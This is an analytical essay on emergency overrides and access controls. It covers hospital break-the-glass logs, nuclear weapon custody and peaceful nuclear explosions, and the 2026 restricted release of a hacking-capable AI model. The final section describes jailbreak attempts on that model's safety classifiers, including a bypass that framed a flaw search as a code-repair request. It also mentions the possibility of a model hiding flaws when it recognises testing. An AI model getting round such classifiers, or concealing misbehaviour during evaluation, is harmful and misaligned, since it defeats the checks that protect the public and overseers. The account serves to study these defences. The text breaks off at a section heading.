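In most safety-critical systems the rule is to refuse access when in doubt, but in health care the rule is to allow it, according to Hystad's Norwegian master's thesis on access to patient records, *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal* (2014). An override lets a hospital keep normal permissions fairly narrow without locking a doctor out while a patient is in danger.

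Emergency override also lets staff open records out of curiosity. Hystad cites a 2008 survey of 395 Norwegian doctors, medical secretaries and radiographers, in which 17.6% admitted having read a record at least once without a good professional reason, and 26.5% said that missing permissions had stopped them from doing parts of their job.

### What the logs contained

Røstad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the logs of a Norwegian hospital record system. They found that staff used the override too often and too widely for it to count as an exception. The log was also too large, and the recorded reasons too uninformative, for anyone to audit it for misuse.

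Hystad gives figures from Røstad's later doctoral research, which covered one month at eight hospitals in central Norway. Staff there could bypass their normal permissions through a general exception, for any legitimate need the permissions had missed, or through a separate one for emergencies only. The general exception accounted for 17% of all record openings.

Hystad also reports 54,096 uses of the general exception and 67 of the emergency route, and puts the 67 at 0.07% of openings. These numbers can't all refer to the same total. The counts are probably of patients, since 67 is 0.07% of about 96,000, and *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* describes a Norwegian study of about 100,000 patient records. According to this review, staff opened about half of the records through an override, and about 45% of users were involved. The review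 also mentions 12,298 staff, but it is unclear whether these are all users or only those who used the override. If this reading is right, staff bypassed the normal permissions for more than half of the patients whose records they opened that month.

For Sørlandet hospital in southern Norway, Hystad obtained the reasons that staff selected in August and September 2013.

| Reason selected | Uses | Share |
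|---|---|---|
| Internal checks and quality assurance | 10,031 | 29.9% |
| Enquiry from a clinician treating the patient | 6,733 | 20.1% |
| Finishing work after treatment | 4,844 | 14.4% |
| Documents for public bodies, legal bodies or insurers | 4,375 | 13.0% |
| Enquiry from the patient | 3,091 | 9.2% |
| Other non-emergency reasons | 4,323 | 12.9% |
| Emergency | 180 | 0.5% |
| **Total** | **33,577** | **100%** |

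Almost all of this is ordinary hospital work. The recorded reasons aren't fully reliable, because staff could pick the wrong one, but the job titles also suggest routine use. Over the two months, secretaries averaged about 20 overrides each and senior doctors fewer than eight. Those averages imply that secretaries made about 35% of all overrides.

The share was similar at Rikshospitalet in Oslo, where about 15% of the documents that staff opened came through the general exception. A third of the exception's heaviest users did not consciously choose among the listed reasons. Researchers interviewed 17 frequent users, and half found the procedure irritating, while the other half said you get used to it.

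Noer Alassia, Benítez and colleagues (2015), in *Validating the Access to an Electronic Health Record*, studied 20.5 million accesses at a large hospital in Buenos Aires between July 2013 and June 2014. The hospital's rules covered 85% of them. For the other 15%, or more than 8,000 a day, a window prompted staff for a reason. They could choose one from a list or type their own, and 52% of the typed reasons were meaningless or unclear. Over the year, staff typed fewer reasons and more often chose "patient under my care", which took two clicks. Noer Alassia and colleagues suspect staff were simply learning the fastest way past the window.

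In the rule B > C + p × L, requiring users to enter a reason raises C only slightly, and C falls again with practice. But these logs don't establish that rare use became routine. Most cover a single period, so they can't show whether use had grown. Norway's general exception was also meant for any legitimate need, so most of its uses may well have been within the rules.

### Where overrides were rare

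Norwegian hospitals rarely used the emergency route. The eight hospitals used it 67 times in a month, if Hystad's figure counts uses, and Sørlandet used it 180 times in two months. This was probably because staff could use the general exception for everything else. The emergency route also took more effort, since systems commonly required a written reason and a password, and hospitals were supposed to follow up every use as an incident under Norway's security code. The counts may understate how often emergencies occurred, because a doctor in a hurry could also have used the general exception.

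Australia's national system, My Health Record, had few overrides for a different reason: few patients had restricted access to their records. Patients can limit who sees their record, and health workers can override those limits in an emergency. According to *Third party minimum cyber compliance for My Health Record skipped* (2019), a news report on an official audit, overrides made up 0.1% of accesses in March 2019. Patients had put an access code on only about 0.1% of records.

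Even so, most of the emergency uses were improper. PortSwigger's *Audit finds centralized database puts patient privacy at risk* quotes the auditors' finding that staff used the function as intended in only 8.2% of cases. In the other cases, staff had declared an emergency to open a record that had no restrictions, which looks more like confusion than snooping. Monthly use rose from 80 in July 2018 to 205 in March 2019, but the system switched from opt-in to opt-out enrolment over the same period, so the rise may only reflect the larger number of records.

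A low count of overrides is therefore evidence that a reserve is working only if it reflects restraint by staff. The count can also be low because staff have an easier way into the records, or because normal permissions are so wide that nobody needs the override.

### How a full log hides misuse

The trouble starts with permissions that don't fit the work. A panel of staff at Sørlandet ranked the system's problems, and the biggest was that it did not automatically open enough of the records they needed. The second was that the list of reasons for using the override often lacked the true one. A secretary who needs a closed record to answer an insurer's letter will use the override, and may have to give a reason that isn't quite right. Each such use is harmless, but it adds an entry to the log that an auditor must tell apart from snooping.

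Sørlandet's staff made about 3,850 overrides a week. An auditor who could review 100 entries a week would need more than 38 weeks to read them. If four of the entries were snooping and the auditor picked 100 at random, each of the four would have a 2.6% chance of being read, and the chance of reading at least one would be about 10%. The auditor would still have to recognise it as snooping, which would be difficult because the snooper had probably chosen the same reason as everybody else.

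If the hospital changed its normal permissions so that ordinary work no longer needed the override, about 21 emergency uses would remain each week at Sørlandet's rate. The four snoopers would bring the total to 25 entries, and the auditor could read them all and phone the people involved.

Heavy use of the override therefore makes snooping less risky. A snooper's expected penalty is the punishment multiplied by the chance of being caught, and that chance shrinks with every legitimate entry. In the SWAT and FBI cases, growth in routine use was a problem mainly because of the uses themselves, but with hospital records even harmless routine use does damage because it weakens the check on harmful use.

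Staff at Rikshospitalet opened records more than a million times in October 2010. If the 15% share of overrides held that month, checking only the overrides, as hospitals often did, would still have meant reviewing around 150,000 entries. *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, a Norwegian simulation study, found that a large hospital could not feasibly audit all its overrides, and that auditing even a few percent would be a very large job.

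### Better-fitting permissions

Røstad concluded in her thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), that permissions should follow the process of care. Norwegian hospitals have moved towards this with *decision-based access*. When a doctor refers a patient or books a check-up, the staff who will carry out that decision get access to the record until they have finished the work.

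Sørlandet switched to decision-based access in October 2012. The 33,577 overrides in the table come from about a year later, so the change clearly did not solve the problem. It may have helped, but Hystad has no count from before the switch for comparison. The software couldn't match permissions to every user's work, and staff complained about the override, so the hospital gave some of them wider permissions than it had planned.

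Wider permissions reduce the number of overrides, but they may let a snooper open a record without one, and that access would not appear on the list that auditors check.

The reasons staff typed at the Buenos Aires hospital were a better guide to which permissions to add. Noer Alassia and colleagues sorted them and found that 19% came from nutrition staff, 12% concerned referrals and 12% concerned billing, all regular jobs that the rules had overlooked. The hospital planned to write rules for such work, allow other access only to family doctors and registered care teams, and keep an emergency button backed by quick checks. The study ended before these changes, so it did not measure their effect.

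### Warnings and follow-up

The best data on warnings come from São João hospital in Porto. Portuguese law limits genetic information to specialists in the field, and from May 2009 the hospital showed a warning to anyone else who tried to open a genetic report. The warning explained the law and the possible consequences, and the user had to give a reason before continuing. Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues (2013) compared the logs from before and after the hospital introduced the warning, in *Log Analysis of Human Computer Interactions Regarding Break The Glass Accesses*.

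| | November 2007 to April 2009 | May 2009 to December 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports opened by authorised staff | 159 | 567 |
| Reports opened by other staff | 842 | 3,071 |
| Attempts abandoned after the warning | No warning | 2,537 |

The access counts show no sign that the warning reduced the number of reports that unauthorised staff opened, even though staff abandoned 45% of attempts after seeing it. Unauthorised staff opened 84% of the reports accessed both before and after the warning was introduced. Their monthly accesses rose by 49%, while those of authorised staff, who never saw the warning, rose by 46%. If the warning had kept many people out, accesses by unauthorised staff should have grown more slowly than those by authorised staff. The comparison is rough because the authorised group was small.

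Ferreira and colleagues suggest that some users mistook the warning for an error and tried again, which could explain the contradiction. In 93% of the abandoned attempts, the user closed the browser instead of clicking the button to decline. The three people who overrode most often also abandoned about 40% of their attempts.

When people continued past the warning, 40% of the reasons they gave were urgency, and 27% were that they belonged, or should belong, to the authorised group. One user chose the second reason all 131 times over four years. Among those who wrote their own reason, about half said they were the patient's doctor and had ordered the test. If that was true, the list of authorised staff was wrong, and a warning was unlikely to stop them.

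A named person who asks about each override should be a stronger deterrent than a pop-up. Norway's rule on following up emergency uses is an example, but its effect can't be distinguished in the logs from that of the general exception. Hospitals have tested after-the-fact review of antibiotics in trials, but the evidence on following up overrides is mostly what staff say about being logged. Worryingly, 5.1% of respondents in the 2008 survey said they had at least once avoided reading something they should have read because the system would record it. In a later survey of 264 staff at Oslo University Hospital, 14.7% agreed at least slightly that logging had stopped them in this way.

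*An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026) proposes that each emergency request produce a signed digital token that limits which parts of the record the user may see and for how long. This would reduce the harm from a single misuse even if nobody reviewed it, but the design has no measured results.

### Matching accesses to appointments

Computers can do much of the auditor's sorting by searching other hospital data for a reason for each access. If a patient had an appointment with a doctor on Tuesday, the appointment explains the doctor's access that day. *Explanation-Based Auditing* (2011) proposes generating such explanations automatically, using the University of Michigan's record system as an example.

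Denmark does something similar nationally. *Nationwide citizen access to their health data* describes how the system compares record accesses with hospital admissions, payments to family doctors and referrals to specialists. If a family doctor or specialist opens a record and the system finds no sign that they were treating the patient, the patient gets a letter. The patient often knows at once whether the visit took place, whereas an auditor would have to investigate. Officials also check a random sample of the logs. They find a small number of abuses each year, some of which end in a criminal sentence. The low number could mean that staff rarely snoop or that the checks miss most snooping.

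Oslo University Hospital tested a program that scored each access to a record by how much it departed from normal patterns. Hystad reports that the program analysed about 7.3 million record openings and gave 150 of them an especially high score. Managers followed up on 29 of those. An auditor who reads 100 entries a week could review all 150 in a week and a half, even if the hospital didn't reduce its overrides first. The pilot didn't measure how much snooping the program missed. The hardest cases for any matching system are probably staff who are treating the patient but read parts of the record they don't need.

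## Nuclear explosives in war and in industry

Governments have been far more restrained with nuclear weapons than hospital staff have been with closed records. The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since. Nobody could use one as quietly as a hospital secretary can open a closed record, which takes a few clicks and which hardly anyone will notice.

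Governments used nuclear explosives much more freely outside war. Between 1965 and 1988 the Soviet Union set off 122 nuclear explosions for civilian purposes, such as storing fuel, digging reservoirs and sealing burning gas wells. The United States ran a smaller programme called Plowshare. The same governments controlled both the weapons and the industrial explosives, so comparing the two helps show what restrained them in war.

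### Nuclear explosions for civilian work

*The Soviet Program for Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Explosions* (Nordyke, 1998) lists the Soviet explosions by purpose. Nordyke used to work at Livermore, an American weapons laboratory that took part in Plowshare, and he thinks well of some of the technology.

| Purpose | Explosions |
|---|---|
| Studying the Earth's crust with shock waves | 39 |
| Storage caverns | 25 |
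| Raising oil and gas output | 21 |
| Making heavy elements | 13 |
| Reservoirs, dams and a canal | 10 |
| Sealing runaway gas wells | 5 |
| Other | 9 |

The gas wells came closest to being emergencies. In December 1963 drillers lost control of a well at Urtabulak in Uzbekistan, and more than 12 million cubic metres of gas escaped each day for almost three years, enough to supply St Petersburg. After other methods failed, engineers drilled a slanting hole that passed about 35 metres from the well, deep underground. In September 1966 they set off a 30-kiloton device in the hole, about twice as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The explosion squeezed the well shut, and the flame went out 23 seconds later.

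Soviet engineers sealed three more wells this way and failed with a fifth. The early successes gave the programme's leaders confidence, and they began to consider many other uses. The benefit B in the rule B > C + p × L may have been smaller than it looked. Nordyke thinks American drilling techniques might have closed the four wells without a nuclear explosion.

Engineers set off nuclear explosions in deep salt beds to create caverns where gas companies could store liquid fuel. One cavern near Orenburg stayed in use for 18 years. At two other sites, almost half the salt caverns failed, and water leaking in was a serious problem.

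Nuclear explosives worked less well for excavation. In January 1965, a 140-kiloton explosion at Chagan, in Kazakhstan, made a crater 408 metres wide that filled with river water. Soviet planners then proposed using several hundred nuclear explosives to dig part of a canal that would carry water from a north-flowing river to the Caspian Sea. In a 1971 trial with three explosives, the wet ground slumped and left a trench only 10 to 15 metres deep.

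The United States carried out 27 Plowshare tests with 35 detonations between December 1961 and May 1973, according to an official summary, *Plowshare Program*. Much of the work was preparation for a new canal across Central America, which was never built. Only three tests were industrial trials, all attempts to release natural gas from dense rock. The first, Gasbuggy, raised gas production to between six and eight times its previous rate, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Plowshare Program*.

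The civilian explosions count as routine use if nuclear explosives were meant for war or deterring it, but neither government had promised to limit them to that, and each set up its civilian programme deliberately. The American programme was also public, so people could object to it, which makes it a poor example of function creep in Koops's sense. The Soviet programme was secret, and people living nearby seldom knew what it was doing. Some of its stated purposes may also have been false. Russian newspapers later reported that three explosions described as reservoir experiments were really a search for a new weapons test site, and Nordyke finds this consistent with the history of Soviet testing.

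### Contamination

Most of the Soviet explosions were deep enough to trap their radioactivity at first. Five released some promptly, four by accident and one as its designers had expected. Gas escaped at 26 sites in all, mostly when workers drilled back into the cavities or put them to industrial use. Nordyke reports that radiation outside the limited industrial areas had returned to normal at nearly all the deep explosion sites. But Russia must restrict and monitor buried radioactive material indefinitely at more than 100 places.

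The cratering explosions were dirtier. About a fifth of Chagan's radioactivity escaped into the air, and both the United States and Japan detected it over Japan. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 forbade explosions that spread radioactive debris beyond a country's borders. When the United States complained, the Soviet government replied that the leak was insignificant, and the matter was eventually dropped. Almost sixty years later, Aktayev, Subbotin and colleagues were still investigating the source of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, in groundwater near the crater (*Characterization of geological and lithological features*, 2024).

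Contamination could also ruin the product. In 1969 engineers set off two explosions to raise output from an oil field near Perm. A Russian scientist later wrote that radioactive material had spread to about 65 production wells. The atomic energy ministry confirmed that regional refineries would not accept oil from the site.

The American gas tests had a similar problem. NNSS's *Plowshare Program* (2023), an official fact sheet, states that Gasbuggy and the second test, Rulison, released no radioactivity because the rock contained it. That statement applies to the explosions, but the gas that companies hoped to sell contained tritium. The Center for Land Use Interpretation's *Rio Blanco Nuclear Test Site, Colorado* says the gas from the third test was too radioactive to sell. Nordyke disputes that the danger was large, because engineers expected such gas to expose the public to less than 1%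 of natural background radiation. He blames the public's refusal to accept any added radioactivity.

### Why the explosions stopped

Plowshare ended in the mid-1970s. From 1967 the government had expected companies to pay 90% of the field costs of an industrial test rather than half, which discouraged them. A gas business would also have needed hundreds of nuclear-treated wells over several decades. James Schlesinger, who joined the Atomic Energy Commission in 1971, saw that peaceful explosions of any kind could matter economically only if companies used them widely, but that each new site would be another possible source of radioactivity.

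The Soviet programme lasted longer, although opposition to diverting rivers helped to stop the canal. The effort to ban weapons tests finally ended the programme, because a government can learn something about weapon design from any nuclear explosion, whatever its declared purpose. In 1974 India described its first nuclear test as a "peaceful nuclear explosion experiment", and countries around the world rejected the description. Negotiators had been looking for a safe exception for peaceful explosions since 1958. They considered inspecting each other's devices, drawing on a sealed international stockpile, and having each side use the other's explosives, but none of these ideas solved the problem.

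In 1977 the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev offered to stop peaceful explosions for as long as a complete test ban lasted. The talks failed, and the explosions continued until September 1988. In 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev suspended weapons tests and extended the suspension to industrial explosions. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits both, although the World Nuclear Association's *Peaceful Nuclear Explosions* notes that the treaty has not yet entered into force. Outsiders can check a ban on all nuclear explosions by looking for explosions, but a civilian exception would require them to judge each government's purpose.

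### Who holds the weapons and who may order their use

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the civilian Atomic Energy Commission initially held the American nuclear bombs, so the armed forces could not use one without first obtaining it from the commission. *Guarding the guardians*, a history of the policy, calls this "assertive control". In 1948 President Truman refused a military request for custody of the bombs.

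The separation did not last. Truman released a small number of bombs to the Air Force in 1951, during the Korean War, and President Eisenhower transferred many more. Military planners feared that a surprise attack would leave no time to collect weapons from a civilian store. The U.S. Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978) describes the heavy U.S. reliance on overseas deployment in the 1950s, which made civilian custody harder to maintain. President Johnson transferred the remaining finished weapons to the military in 1967.

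Even American officials were unsure how much control they still had in Europe. In correspondence reproduced by OpEdNews, a State Department official wrote that the department needed to know more about the arrangements at NATO bases to defend the claim that the United States still had "adequate custody and control".

The decision to use a nuclear weapon belonged to the president throughout. After the bombing of Nagasaki, Truman ordered that nobody drop another atomic bomb without his express authority. The armed forces therefore need the president's prior approval, but the president does not need anyone else's. No law lists the circumstances that would justify an attack, so the president alone judges when one is justified.

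The requirement for the president's prior approval also had an exception. In the late 1950s Eisenhower authorised some senior commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons in certain emergencies, such as an attack in which they could not reach him. This resembles a hospital letting doctors give a first dose without prior approval, except that a later review could not undo a nuclear explosion. Later presidents kept versions of these instructions, which the government kept secret for decades, and the commanders never used the authority.

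### The two-person rule and coded locks

The two-person rule requires two qualified people to be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon or its controls, each able to spot a mistake or misconduct by the other. A missile launch requires both members of the crew. Sharing the keys to an AI system among several people would apply the same idea.

In 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks, known as Permissive Action Links, for American nuclear weapons in NATO countries. A locked weapon will not arm until someone enters a code that higher command holds. One worry was that an unstable host government might seize the weapons and launch them, according to Gizmodo's *For 20 Years the Nuclear Launch Code at US Minuteman Silos* (2013). The United States later fitted such locks more widely.

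Both controls depend on the people who work under them. Blair (2015), a former missile launch officer who later campaigned to abolish nuclear weapons, writes that crews routinely slept on duty, which broke the two-person rule, and that the Air Force ignored it. He also cites a list of nearly 1,500 incidents involving Air Force nuclear weapons between 2009 and 2013. The incidents range from broken equipment to deliberate violations of safety rules, so the total is not a count of near-disasters.

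### The dispute over eight zeros

The Minuteman is a long-range missile that the United States keeps in underground silos. Crews had to unlock it electronically before launching it. Blair's best-known claim is that the unlocking code was 00000000 until 1977 and that every crew knew it. If so, the lock gave no protection against the crews.

Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reported that the Air Force denied this to Congress, stating that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile. In its reply, quoted by Commonplace Facts (2020), the Air Force also described two separate steps: the crew must first unlock the missile, and then two launch centres must command it to launch, using codes that the centres do not store.

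Blair answers that this describes the system after 1977. He quotes a 1973 technical manual that told crews to keep the code switches at 00000000 "under normal conditions". The manual alone doesn't prove that the zeros unlocked anything, since a crew might have entered a different code before launch. But he reports that the launch checklist had no step for entering one, and that crews only had to turn a switch. The 1978 checklist included that step.

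His best evidence is the Strategic Air Command's own history for 1977, which describes a project to end each launch centre's "independent launch capability" by "removing the launch enable code" from the centre. The missiles would then unlock only with a code sent in the launch order. So before the change, crews had the code they needed to unlock the missiles, whether it was eight zeros or some other number. The Air Force's denial covers only the zeros, not the crews' access to the code, which matters more. A lone crew member would still have faced other obstacles, including the second set of keys.

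The effective lock was introduced in 1977 to make up for a weaker two-person rule. The Air Force wanted to save money by using fewer crews, which meant more frequent shifts, so it had decided to let one member of each pair sleep.

### Deterrence, taboo or prudence

These controls make it harder for a soldier or a thief to use a nuclear weapon without permission, but they don't explain why presidents and other leaders have chosen not to use one.

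Deterrence is the simplest explanation for nuclear restraint. A leader who attacks a nuclear-armed state, or its ally, may lose cities in return. This probably accounts for much of the restraint between the United States and the Soviet Union, but it doesn't cover every case. The Soviet Union had no bomb until 1949. The United States later fought in Korea and Vietnam, where North Korea and North Vietnam had no bomb and China had none until 1964. Soviet support for these opponents may still have deterred American leaders, so the two wars weaken the explanation without refuting it.

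The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that a moral taboo developed around nuclear weapons. According to Washington Monthly (2011), it would be a taboo in the strict sense if people still thought nuclear use was wrong even when they came to see it as more useful. American leaders have changed how they talk about using nuclear weapons. Lawyers, Guns and Money (2011), a politics blog, observed that almost nobody in Washington seriously proposed a nuclear attack to stop Iran's weapons programme, whereas some policymakers in the early Cold War had thought preventive nuclear war was a good option.

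A weaker version is that leaders follow a tradition of prudence. They avoid nuclear weapons because a first use would set a precedent others might follow, and because allies would object. American planners were considering allies by 1950, when NSC 68, a major policy paper quoted by Schwartz (2024), predicted that Americans would probably rally behind a nuclear war against the Soviet Union but that many Western Europeans would doubt it was just. Prudence is less secure than a taboo, because a leader who expected a large enough benefit could decide the precedent was worth setting.

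### What the public would accept

Survey experiments can help separate a taboo from prudence. In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) asked Americans about a possible attack and varied how likely nuclear and conventional weapons were to succeed. Support for the nuclear option grew as its advantage grew, although better odds should have changed few minds if people held a taboo. Most of those who still preferred conventional weapons were worried about setting a dangerous precedent rather than morally opposed. Press and colleagues concluded that the public's aversion was weak and depended mainly on military usefulness.

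Sagan and Valentino later asked Americans about a hypothetical war with Iran that posed a choice like Truman's in 1945, between a costly invasion and an atomic attack on a city. A majority backed a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians.

Later experiments in the United States and India, described on Lawfare, randomly varied which country used the nuclear weapon. The scenarios included a war with Iran and a terrorist group with a deeply buried atomic laboratory. Between 37% and 54% of respondents supported nuclear use even by a foreign country, and support was no lower for an ally's attack than for their own government's. None of the imagined targets had nuclear weapons, so respondents did not have to consider nuclear retaliation.

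Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that such surveys use invented scenarios without real political stakes. People may give a bolder answer on a questionnaire than they would in a crisis. The public also doesn't make the decision, and a taboo could be strong among the officials who do. The surveys are good evidence that public opinion would not reliably stop a president who claimed a clear military advantage, but much weaker evidence about why presidents have held back.

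### Why the locks deserve only part of the credit

The timing alone rules out locks as the main cause of restraint. Seventeen years passed without nuclear use in war before Kennedy's order, and if Blair is right, 32 years passed before Minuteman crews needed a code from outside. Restraint continued during this time even as several formal controls weakened. The armed forces gained custody of the weapons, and some commanders had authority to use them without asking.

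Soviet leaders set off about five civilian nuclear explosions a year, using devices from the same laboratories that designed their weapons, but never used a nuclear weapon in war. A lock can't explain that difference, since the government had the codes in both cases. But the consequences were very different. An explosion a mile under Uzbekistan killed no enemy and invited no retaliation, and the government could keep it secret. A nuclear attack would be unmistakable, would probably kill thousands of people at once, and might provoke nuclear retaliation.

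These features also block the usual ways that rare use becomes routine. FBI agents searched Americans' messages by accident because of a default setting, and SWAT teams moved from sieges to drug raids one warrant at a time. Nuclear war has no comparably small first step. Because nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, leaders have seen no series of apparently safe uses that would lower their estimate of p, and they have no recent precedent to cite.

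The record is also weaker evidence than its length suggests. If the risk were the same each year and independent of other years, 81 years without nuclear use would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a yearly risk above about 3.6%. At a risk of 1% a year, there would still be a 44% chance of going 81 years without nuclear use. The real risk has surely varied, rising in crises such as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

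Locks and the two-person rule probably helped with the narrower problem they were designed for, use without permission. No one has launched a nuclear weapon without permission, although crew discipline could also explain that. Neither control would stop a leader who decided that a small, accurate weapon could destroy a bunker with few deaths and little risk of retaliation. Such weapons could provide a smaller first step into nuclear war, which has not existed so far.

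## Restricted release of AI models with advanced hacking ability

Negotiators never found a safe exception for industrial nuclear explosions, because a government can learn about weapons from any such explosion. In 2026 AI companies began attempting a similar exception for models that are very good at breaking into computers. They use *restricted release*: giving a model only to vetted outside users, or giving the public a version with some abilities blocked. In April Anthropic gave its best hacking model only to a few dozen organisations. Nine weeks later it was selling the public an equally capable model with some abilities blocked.

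### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model whose hacking ability came from its skill at coding and reasoning. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes thousands of serious software flaws that the model had found, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The model found nearly all the flaws without human guidance and worked out how to exploit many of them.

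Anthropic withheld the details of most of these flaws until they were fixed, so outsiders could check the fixed examples but not the total number.

Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to use the model for defence instead of releasing it. The project's 11 launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. All of them could use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use.

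The trigger for using Mythos was a purpose, defensive security work. Because software always has flaws to fix, a partner could run the model all day without breaking the terms. By 2 June, the first partners, about 50 of them, had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). This use was heavy but still within the purpose for which Anthropic reserved the model. Drift would mean partners using Mythos for ordinary programming, or people outside the defensive work gaining access to its hacking ability.

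In April, Bloomberg reported that a small group of unauthorised people had gained access to Mythos Preview through one of Anthropic's outside vendors. Anthropic said it was investigating. Anthropic had not chosen to give them access, so this was a leak rather than a drift towards wider release. But each new partner adds another possible source of leaks.

On 2 June Anthropic expanded the group by about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, health care and communications. Each first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of these organisations could affect more than 100 million people. It also expected hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals to need the most advanced cyber tools eventually, so it did not plan to keep the group small.

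### What Anthropic said had to change first

In April Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but wanted its customers to eventually use models of the same class "at scale". Before then, it said, it needed to "make progress in developing cybersecurity (and other) safeguards" that "detect and block the model's ...". It would try new safeguards on a less dangerous model first.

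This condition was easy to meet because any amount of "progress" would count, and Anthropic named neither a test the safeguards had to pass nor an outsider to judge the result.

In a post on 2 June, Anthropic set a stricter condition, saying that general release would require "highly robust safeguards" that it and, as far as it knew, every other developer had "yet to develop". On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and called the safeguards "now robust enough for a general release".

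In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and outside testers were already attacking the safeguards. The results that came in after 2 June may have been better than expected, or Anthropic may have released Fable 5 even though it fell short of the standard in the earlier post. Dianne Na Penn, a product head at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the timing had much to do with the company's growing confidence in its safeguards.

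The June release met the April condition as Anthropic wrote it. The company had followed its plan to test blocks on hacking requests in weaker models, adding them to the Opus models that came after Claude Opus 4.6, which had none. Tests showed that Fable 5 was harder to misuse than those models. It is uncertain whether the release met the higher standard of 2 June, because Anthropic never said what level of robustness counted as "highly robust".

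Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) presented the release as a rapid change of position, in which Anthropic went from treating the model as too disruptive for any existing safeguards to releasing a public version in less than three months. The release came quickly, but the April announcement had already stated the goal of wide use. Anthropic never put Mythos Preview itself on general sale, although this matters little because its public successor was at least as capable.

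### One model in two forms

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on the same day. They are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is available to the public, while Mythos went to the Glasswing partners with the blocks on hacking requests removed.

The blocks are *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that check a conversation for signs of dangerous use. If a user asks Fable 5 to debug a website, the classifiers should find nothing wrong, and Fable answers. If the user asks for a program that breaks into a bank, a classifier should flag the request and have Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, reply instead. The user sees a notice of the switch. The classifiers also cover biology, chemistry and attempts to copy Fable's abilities by training a competing model on its answers.

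Anthropic said at launch that the classifiers were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, and that Fable 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5 in the rest. That figure is an average over all customers, so the rate will be far higher for people who work in computer security or biology.

Most flagged requests are probably harmless. If 100 sessions in every million were real attacks (an invented figure) and the classifiers flagged 5% of sessions, including every attack, they would flag 50,000 sessions, of which only one in 500 would be an attack. No team could investigate them all by hand. Hospital overrides also produce many harmless log entries, but the user gets into the record at once and an auditor may look later. Anthropic's classifiers block the stronger answer immediately, so the protection does not depend on anyone reading the log.

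Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that are probably safe, which it calls a "safety margin". Someone who tricks a classifier slightly may therefore get only a harmless answer. The margin was larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and the company acknowledged that it would frustrate users.

Under this design, Anthropic withholds certain answers instead of the whole model. In April, only selected organisations could use a model of this class. Since June, anybody with a paid plan has been able to use one for tasks such as spreadsheets or computer games. The restriction on general use therefore ended within nine weeks, but the public still cannot use the model's hacking ability, provided the classifiers work.

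These safeguards are designed to stop users from misusing the model, but they do not remove a hidden flaw in the model. Fable and Mythos would share any such flaw, and it could show up in ordinary work. In Anthropic's automated tests, Mythos 5 showed little deception or other misaligned behaviour, about as much as Opus 4.8. The results are somewhat reassuring, but they would not rule out such a flaw if the model could recognise that it was being tested.

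### How well the blocks hold

A *jailbreak* is a way of wording requests so that a model gives answers its developer meant to block. Most jailbreaks unlock one kind of answer, but a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of dangerous abilities, such as hacking in general.

Before launch, Anthropic offered rewards to outsiders who could find a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, and nobody did in more than 1,000 hours of testing. In a separate test by an outside partner, Fable 5 did not comply with any single-message request for help with a cyberattack, even when the request used one of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. But the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short trial.

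Finding no jailbreak in 1,000 hours of testing rules out only a discovery rate above about one per 330 hours of similar effort (3 divided by the number of hours, as with the safe uses of a shuttle). If the true rate were one per 1,000 hours, attackers who spent 10,000 hours would expect to find ten, and they could share any they found. Anthropic thinks completely preventing universal jailbreaks is probably impossible. It aims to make them slow and expensive to find, so that it can notice an attack and respond before many people use the technique.

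Anthropic therefore began keeping all traffic on models of this class, including traffic from business customers, for 30 days. Reviewing it later can reveal an attack that someone spread over many innocent-looking requests. This may help Anthropic stop the next misuse, but Anthropic cannot take back a working attack program that a user has already copied.

Amazon researchers found another failure within days of the launch, when they got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a technique that essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws.

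Repairing flaws in code is an ordinary job for a programmer, and a model cannot do it without finding the flaws first. Anthropic later tested weaker models on the same code. Many could find the same flaws, and all could produce the same demonstration. If these results are right, the bypass gave an attacker almost nothing new, but it showed that a permitted repair job differs little from a forbidden search for weaknesses.

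Anthropic trained another classifier, which blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. If 1% of attempts succeeded, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts would not be independent, and repeated ones might attract attention. Anthropic says the few answers that get through lack the detail an attacker would need.

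The new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, so the share of affected sessions may have risen above the launch figure, at least for programmers.

### The US order of 12 June

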